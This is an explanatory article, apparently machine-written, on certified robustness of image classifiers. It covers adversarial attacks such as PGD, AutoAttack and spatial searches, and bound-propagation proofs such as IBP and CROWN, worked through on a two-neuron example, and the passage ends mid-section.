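# Certified robustness of image classifiers against worst-case input perturbations

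## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate for an image classifier is a proof that no change from a stated set of small changes to a particular image can alter the classifier's answer. Interest in such proofs grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered the pixels of correctly classified images by an amount a person can hardly see, and made the network give wrong answers that they had chosen. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

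"Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses optimisation to find slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. Given an image x and a wrong label, it looks for the smallest change r for which the network assigns x + r that label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the paper solves it approximately. On AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0–1 pixel scale, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The paper also compares these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 found by optimisation reduced its accuracy to 0%.

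Changes that fool one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes they had found for one digit classifier to a size of 0.1 and fed the altered images to a second classifier, trained on a separate set of digit images. The second classifier got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to the largely linear behaviour of networks. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is large when there are thousands of pixels. Random changes mostly cancel one another, so testing a classifier on noisy images gives little information about its worst case.

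### The claim

A classifier turns an image, a list of d pixel values, into one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. If y is the correct class and z_j(x) the score of class j, the margin is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x).

The answer is right while the margin is positive. A robustness claim also needs a perturbation set B(x), which holds all the changed versions of the image that the claim covers. Usually B(x) is a ball of radius ε around x, without the points whose pixel values fall outside 0 to 1. The claim is then

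min over x′ in B(x) of m(x′) > 0.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) formulates verification as determining the sign of this number. The set is far too large to check image by image. A small colour image has 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction, the set holds as many as 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

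A robustness certificate applies to one network, one image x and one set B(x) of perturbed versions of x, so a second photograph of the same object needs its own proof. The certificate also relies on every image in B(x) showing the same thing as x, which is not always true. A network can give the same wrong answer across all of B(x), so a proof that the answer never changes counts toward certified accuracy only if the answer is correct.

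A certificate at radius ε also holds at every smaller radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller ones. Each correctly classified image therefore has a true robust radius, the largest distance within which every perturbed version of the image is still classified correctly.

### Measuring the size of a change

Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single pixel value moves; the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. For any change δ to d values,

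‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For the 3,072-value image, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 0.031. If all of them move that far, the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows one value to move by half its range, but if all values move equally, each can move by only about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Neither ball contains the other, so a certificate for one does not cover the other, and comparing two radii requires knowing their norms.

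Most results come from four collections of images, with radii that have become customary.

| Test set | Content | Classes | Values per image (d) | √d | Common radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 784 | 28 | ℓ∞ 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | ℓ∞ 2/255 and 8/255; ℓ2 from 36/255 to 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced photographs | 200 | 12,288 | 110.9 | ℓ∞ 1/255; ℓ2 36/255 |
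| ImageNet | photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 150,528 | 388 | ℓ2 from 0.5 to 3 |

The radius of 0.1 on MNIST is larger than 8/255, but the digits are nearly black and white and stay perfectly legible after a grey shift of that size. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 is too small to cover a change of 1/255 to every channel value, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 1.52.

### Attacks and certificates bracket the truth

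The figure one would like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of test images that the classifier gets right across their whole perturbation sets. Two cheaper figures enclose it. An attack is a search for a member of B(x) that the classifier gets wrong. If it succeeds, the image is certainly not robust; if it fails, a better search might still succeed. The share of images that survive an attack, the empirical robust accuracy, can therefore only be too high. A certificate errs in the other direction, since a robust image may lack a proof merely because the method of proof is weak. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state the result as a bracket:

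certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, an attack makes it misclassify 300 of these, and a verifier certifies 450 of the rest. The true robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%, with 150 images undecided. Later work can narrow this range from either end, but the lower figure is more trustworthy. It will remain valid provided the proofs and the software behind them are correct, while the upper figure may fall because new attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked successful at publication.

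The gap between the certified and attack bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two radii on ten MNIST images. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the largest radius the method could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. For networks trained to be certifiable, the factor was below 1.5. The gap can also close completely. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) examined an MNIST classifier at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 and found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others, so the classifier's robust accuracy on the test set at that radius is exactly 95.62%.

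### Sound, complete and probabilistic

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Soundness alone is not enough, because a program that never certifies anything is also sound. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) defines a certification method in a way that allows such a program, since a result of "true" guarantees the property over the whole set, but "false" leaves open whether it holds. A verifier should therefore also be tight, returning "true" for as many of the robust images as possible.

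Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example in every case. It works with the exact set of scores that the network can produce on B(x). An incomplete verifier replaces that set with a larger, simpler one that contains it. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, neither does the exact set, and the certificate is valid. If the larger set does contain a wrong answer, the network may not actually produce that answer for any image in B(x). Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit, like an incomplete one, resolves only some cases, although it will resolve more if given more time.

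Most of the definitions so far assume a deterministic proof. Some methods instead run the classifier on random samples and issue a certificate that may be false with probability at most α, a small value fixed in advance. The randomness comes from the sampling, not from how an adversary picks the image. With α = 0.001, a thousand runs produce on average at most one false certificate. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods, listed no method that was both probabilistic and complete.

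### An example to solve by hand

The networks in most of this work use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with this function is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Take a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

The "image" in this toy example is the point (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5. The perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, a square in which both inputs range from −1 to 1. (The usual pixel limits of 0 and 1 don't apply here.) There are four cases, depending on which neurons are active, and each is easy to solve because the margin is linear within it.

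| Active neurons | Margin | Lowest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| h1 only | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| h2 only | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| both | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, along the edge x1 = 1 |

The true minimum is 0.5, so the classifier is robust at radius 1. With a general radius ε, the minimum is 2.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at the exact ℓ∞ radius, ε = 1.25. The exact ℓ2 radius is also 1.25, because the point where the margin first reaches zero, (1.25, 0), is at distance 1.25 in both norms. Later sections test each method on this network, and any shortfall from 0.5 or 1.25 is due to the method.

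### Why exact answers are expensive

Two neurons gave four cases, and n neurons can give 2^n. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no trick avoids this growth in general, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates a classic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and asks for an assignment that makes at least one entry in every clause true. Represent true as 1 and false as 0, and give each clause with entries q1, q2, q3 the output

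1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. The clause outputs add up to the number of clauses only if the assignment solves the puzzle. A fast, exact method for telling whether a network can reach a given output would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and few computer scientists believe that is possible. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the argument, including in its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1. They repaired it and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

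Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, but robustness is the claim that no such example exists. There is no known guarantee that this claim, when true, always has a short proof, let alone that the proof can be found.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) measures changes by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest harmful change within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues studied the brute-force method of visiting every region of the input space on which the network is linear. For a network with ℓ layers, n hidden neurons and d inputs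 (3,072 for CIFAR-10), the method's running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d). They proved that this is essentially the best possible in general, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption of complexity theory that no exact verifier can be fast for every starting network, even on average over random noise of standard deviation 2^−11 added to every weight. The difficulty therefore does not depend on the weights lining up exactly. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

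All these theorems concern the worst network an opponent could construct, and the networks people actually verify can be far easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes polynomial once the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound. Large networks can benefit in a related way, because over a small perturbation set many neurons never switch between active and inactive, and those neurons need no case split. Tjeng and colleagues used this to verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. On one MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average and needed no search through cases for the median image.

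Despite this hardness, incomplete methods can also prove robustness quickly, though they fail to certify some robust images, and networks can be trained to make their robustness easier to prove. But hardness does limit scale in practice. *SoK* found that for general networks, the complete methods and the tightest deterministic incomplete methods could handle only models of CIFAR-10 size. Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that difficult cases often still cannot be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

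## Searching for the hardest inputs

It makes sense to attack a network before trying to prove it robust, because a proof can take hours even for a small network, and a single misclassified image in the perturbation set is enough to refute the claim. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs a 40-step gradient attack before searching for a proof. Attacks also give an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

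### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a network's loss with respect to the image measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so a higher loss means a worse answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient to change the image in small steps that raise the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack.

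1. Choose a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the set, by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from a new random point. Stop at the first wrong answer.

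Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ).

The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the unchanged image, and follows from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. For an ℓ2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the change to length ε if it is longer.

Climbing in this way may not reach the highest loss in the set, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but at almost the same loss and without outliers. The researchers conjecture from this that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledge that there may be isolated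 higher peaks that gradient-based methods rarely find.

### A flat quarter of the square

The two-neuron network shows how a gradient search can fail. The attack searches the square of radius 1 for the lowest value of the margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2. The true minimum there is 0.5.

When the search starts at (−0.2, 0.6), only h1 is active and the margin is 2.1. The margin falls as either input grows, so the search raises both inputs in steps of 0.25. Once x2 reaches its limit of 1, the projection holds it there while x1 keeps rising. The margin falls from 2.1 to 1.6, 1.2, 0.95, 0.7 and finally 0.5, at the corner (1, 1). By symmetry, a search that starts with only h2 active ends at (1, −1). If both neurons are active at the start, the search moves straight to the edge x1 = 1, where the margin is also 0.5.

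A search that starts at (−0.6, 0.2) never moves. Both neurons are inactive at and around this point, so the margin is constant at 2.5 and the gradient is zero. The same happens from any starting point where x1 is below −|x2|, a triangle that fills a quarter of the square.

Restarts quickly make this failure unlikely. The chance that five independent starts all land in the triangle is 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. At radius 1 the failure is harmless, since the classifier is robust anyway. But at radius 1.3 the true minimum is −0.1, and a single random start misses the error one time in four. A search that starts from the image itself, at (0, 0), misses it every time, because both neurons are exactly at zero there and standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero.

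### Hidden gradients

Restarts would be useless if the loss were flat across the whole set of allowed perturbations, and some defences have roughly this effect. They remove the gradient that leads to the wrong answers but leave the wrong answers in place. Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that rescaling a classifier's scores can be enough. Multiplying them all by 1,000, for example, doesn't change the classifier's answers, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to 0. A CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had scores large enough for this to happen. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had very little success until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant.

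Randomness can also mislead a gradient search. If a defence adds a random element to the network, the gradient points in a slightly different direction on each run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) proposed averaging the gradient over many runs. By averaging 20 gradients per step, Croce and Hein reduced the robust accuracy of one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier from a published 52.8% to 26.3%.

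A PGD attack may fail because the network is robust or because the gradient is useless, and the measured robust accuracy doesn't show which. Automatic detection of useless gradients is at an early stage. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test that recognised 11 of 12 configurations known to hide gradients, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%.

### AutoAttack

For years, researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attack that tested it, including its step size and number of restarts. Most used only PGD, and poorly chosen settings made the defence look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein replaced these hand-picked tests with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run with the same settings on every network. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

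- **APGD on the cross-entropy.** This version of PGD takes 100 steps and sets its own step size.
- **APGD on a rescaled margin.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, those with the highest scores on the original image.
- **FAB.** Instead of staying within a given radius, it looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack.** It uses no gradients and may evaluate the network 5,000 times per image.

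APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. In a 100-step run, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57. After each halving, APGD returns to the best point found so far, so the search starts wide and gradually becomes local.

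The rescaled margin deals with the multiplied scores described above. Its basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest scores. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 multiplies numerator and denominator alike, so the loss and its gradient remain usable.

Five of the networks that Croce and Hein tested show why one attack is not enough. Two come from adversarial training, which a later paragraph explains. The other three are the defences of Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). All figures are accuracies in per cent.

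| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, rescaled margin | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
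| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The cross-entropy search would have put the fourth network's robust accuracy at 89%, although every one of its test images has an adversarial example. FAB found no adversarial examples on the last network, where random search did best. On MNIST, the query-only attack also found more errors than any gradient attack, even on the adversarially trained network. This does not contradict the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, which concerned only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that robustness to gradient attacks does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

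AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 deterministic networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of PGD, which took far more computation, and obtained 52.81% against AutoAttack's 52.84%. The MNIST network most resistant to AutoAttack came from certified training. It still classified 93.96% of the test images correctly under attack, and at least 93.32% were proven robust, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points.

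An attack with fixed settings can still be weak if the software is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared implementations of the same attacks and found that APGD was close to optimal in its original code but far weaker in ART, a widely available library. Running a reduced attack has a smaller effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omitted FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and it overestimated robust accuracy by about half a percentage point.

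### Searching by queries alone

Square Attack needs only the scores that a network returns, so it also represents an opponent who can submit images but cannot see the weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues built it on random search in *Square Attack* (2019). At each iteration, the attack picks a square patch at a random position, changes the pixels inside it by the full amount that the radius allows, and evaluates the network. The attack tries to minimise the margin (*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024), so it keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink on a preset schedule, so early changes affect large areas and later ones refine them (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022).

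Using the full radius every time keeps the search near the boundary of the perturbation set. For the two-neuron network, two of the square's four corners have the minimal margin of 0.5, so a random choice of corner succeeds half the time, and the flat triangle that stopped PGD does not stop this search. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of this kind.

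### Training on what the search finds

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. For each batch of images, it runs an attack such as PGD against the network's current weights and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two levels, where θ stands for the weights:

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

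"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" treats robust training as a min-max problem, in which the attack looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss and training adjusts the network's weights to minimize that loss. Its best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks in its tests, but they had to be much larger than ordinary classification requires. AutoAttack later lowered the accuracy of comparable networks by only a few points, as the table shows, while it reduced the accuracy of several newer defences to almost zero.

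The method's weakness is in how it estimates the inner maximum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) point out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. Training can reduce that bound while an input with a higher loss remains in the set. The resulting networks are also hard to verify.

Even so, adversarial training produces the highest empirical scores. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 points above that of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the table. The top network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*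 (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which studied how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data.

The second-place entry, MeanSparse, shows the limits of a fixed test. It adds an operation to the leader's trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to the new operation, which used a smooth substitute for it when computing gradients, reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. On ImageNet at radius 4/255, MeanSparse had raised the best AutoAttack score from 59.56% to 59.64% in 2024, a much smaller gain than the 2.18 points it lost on CIFAR-10.

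The leaderboard has changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected 186 robust networks from it. Of these, 98 are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the newest of them date from 2024.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

Rotating a photograph leaves the object the same but may change nearly every pixel value by more than a small ℓ∞ ball allows. Such changes are called semantic transformations because a few meaningful parameters describe them, such as an angle or a shift in pixels. The search then covers perhaps three dimensions instead of thousands, so methods that would be impractical for searching over pixel values can be used.

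Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. They compared three attacks. Grid search tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 combinations in all. Worst-of-10 drew ten combinations at random and kept the most damaging. The gradient attack took 200 PGD steps in the three parameters, which is possible because the rotated image changes smoothly with them. These are the accuracies on networks with standard training:

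| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets. On an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, the gradient attack did not lower accuracy, which was 65.96% before the attack and 66.05% after it, while the grid search lowered it to 32.90%. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they saw many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck, and on MNIST they also saw large flat regions like the triangle in the two-neuron example.

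Rotation also pushes the corners of an image out of the frame, so the classifier may have lost information it needed. To rule this out, the researchers trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet.

Random draws work better when damaging transformations are common. If one in five transformations fools the network, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one that does; if only one in a hundred does, the chance is below 10%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images were vulnerable to only a few grid points, but a considerable share were vulnerable to 20% or more. The many images with only a few damaging points explain why the grid finds so many errors that ten draws miss.

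A grid can also miss errors because it doesn't test the angles between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) checked this with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations and found only minor further losses of accuracy, but only a certificate for rotation covers every angle between grid points.

The other difficulty is the number of combinations to test. Two more parameters with five values each, say scale and shear, would turn 775 combinations into 19,375. To test fewer, Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the losses measured so far and uses it to choose the next transformation, balancing regions where the loss is likely to be high against regions it has hardly explored. Tree search divides the range of parameters into boxes, tests a point in each and subdivides the most promising.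 Both methods can reduce the number of evaluations when the loss varies smoothly, but they can miss a narrow peak.

Even 775 evaluations per image are too many for training. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) therefore reserves grid search for testing and uses worst-of-k in training as well. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which took roughly six times the usual computation. Compared with training on random rotations and shifts, this raised accuracy under the grid attack from 58.90% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.90% to 52.76% on ImageNet. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave no such protection. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under the grid attack from 26.02% to 1.20%, so robustness to one perturbation set can come with greater fragility to another.

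### One search for attacks and proofs

A pixel attack has too many parameters to search with a grid, but the neurons of a ReLU network have a finite number of on-off combinations that an attack can search instead. As in the two-neuron example, the margin is linear for each combination, so an attack can find its lowest value there exactly. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, searched these linear regions and found smaller harmful changes than the leading attack of the time in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

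Larger networks have far too many combinations of active and inactive neurons to check them all. Branch and bound, which the next section treats as a method of proof, fixes one neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other, then computes a lower bound on the margin in each. A branch with a positive bound contains no adversarial example and can be discarded. According to *Fast and Complete* (2020), the splitting continues until the bound is positive in every remaining branch or a counterexample is found. Attacks and proofs can therefore use the same tree, although they explore it in different orders. Verifiers must eliminate every branch and usually split the one with the worst bound first, which makes the tree wide and shallow. An attack needs to find only one adversarial example, which may lie deep in the tree.

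*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which is designed to find adversarial examples quickly. It splits several neurons at once, computes bounds for all the resulting branches in parallel on a graphics processor, and randomly selects which branches to continue, favouring those with the most negative bounds. It also keeps a pool of near misses from less computationally demanding attacks, which are images whose margin is still positive but close to zero. If a neuron has the same state in nearly all of these images, the attack fixes that state to narrow the search. It leaves the other neurons free and uses an exact solver to look for a better combination of their states.

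The tests concentrated on images for which AutoAttack and two forms of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts had found no adversarial example, and which a leading verifier had failed to certify. Six adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 yielded 3,200 such images. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of them, while an exact solver working on the whole problem with the same one-hour time limit found them for 56. On the harder of the two MNIST networks, a successful search took BaB-Attack 167 seconds on average, compared with 2,210 for the solver. The method is much too slow to replace PGD, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images that faster attacks leave undecided. Zhang reports in a talk on the work, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that the method is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

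The 88 examples narrowed the gap more on some networks than on others. On the easier MNIST network, at radius 0.3, the verifier had certified 81.71% of the test images, and earlier attacks had left the upper bound on robust accuracy at 82.18%. BaB-Attack lowered it to 81.98%, closing more than 40% of the gap. On one CIFAR-10 network, at radius 2/255, only 9.00% of the images were certified, while 21.07% had survived the earlier attacks. Finding 26 new adversarial examples lowered the second figure only to 20.81%. The other 1,181 undecided images may be robust, or they may have adversarial examples that no search has found. For two CIFAR-10 networks from certified training, the verifier and the standard attacks together settled all 10,000 test images on one network and all but one on the other.

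## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

Proving that an image is robust requires covering the whole perturbation set, even if every attack on the image has failed. The usual approach is to compute a lower bound on the margin over the set. A positive bound certifies the image, while a negative one leaves open whether it is robust. The methods in this section apply to a trained network without changing its weights. They differ in how much computation they need and in how close their bounds come to the true minimum margin, which is 0.5 for the two-neuron network at radius 1.

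### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, so that input i lies between μ_i − r_i and μ_i + r_i. For an ℓ∞ ball, μ is the image itself and every half-width is ε, apart from pixels near the limits of 0 and 1. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Its outputs then have

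centre Wμ + b and half-width |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An output moves furthest from its centre when each input goes to the end of its interval that matches the sign of its weight. The rule for ReLU is simpler. Since ReLU never falls as its input rises, an input between l and u gives an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

In the two-neuron network, both inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1. The sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 therefore range from −2 to 2, and after the ReLU both neurons range from 0 to 2. IBP's lower bound on the margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2, is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so IBP fails to certify the classifier. At a general radius ε the bound is 2.5 − 4ε, which is positive for radii below 0.625, half the exact value.

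The bound is so low because IBP does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no single input brings both to 2.

Such losses can build up with depth. For example, suppose an affine layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Two of these layers in a row give (2a, 2b), so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. IBP computes a half-width of 2 after the first layer and 4 after the second, where the true half-width is still 2. After twenty such layers, its intervals would be 1,024 times too wide, even though the network contains no ReLU.

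A classifier with many classes needs one bound for each wrong class j, on the difference z_y − z_j. Merging the subtraction into the last affine layer can tighten the bound, because bounding the two scores separately would again ignore that they depend on the same inputs to that layer. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is why training methods use IBP.

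### Replacing ReLUs with lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Affine layers need no approximation for this, and neither does a ReLU whose input has the same sign across the whole perturbation set. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input z can take either sign. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph of h = ReLU(z) is a bent line, and the smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle:

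h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A linear-programming solver can minimise the margin over all the triangles together, but this is slow for a network with many thousands of neurons. CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps just one line below each unstable neuron and one above it:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

It then works backwards from the output to the pixels.

1. Find l and u for every neuron, either with IBP or by applying the steps below to each neuron as if it were the output.
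2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each unstable neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Both replacements can only reduce the sum.
4. Substitute the affine formula for each z, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer further back.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only pixels remain, and minimise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set.

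The last step has a closed formula. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the image x, the minimum of a linear function with weights a and constant c is a·x + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces ‖a‖₁. CROWN multiplies the weight matrices together before it takes any absolute values, so it gives the exact range in the example with twenty affine layers. Computing l and u in this way takes many backward passes. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less computation, takes the bounds on the hidden layers from IBP and, as Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses CROWN's lines only to bound the final output.

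For the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Both neurons have weight −1 in the margin, and the upper lines give

margin ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2)/2 − 1 − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − x1.

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with separate intervals. The bound is lowest at x1 = 1, where it equals −0.5. This is better than −1.5, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness. At radius ε the bound is 2.5 − 3ε, so linear relaxation can prove robustness only up to a radius of 0.833. In an ℓ2 ball the sum and the difference vary less, and the same calculation proves robustness up to a radius of about 1.04.

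### Optimising the slopes

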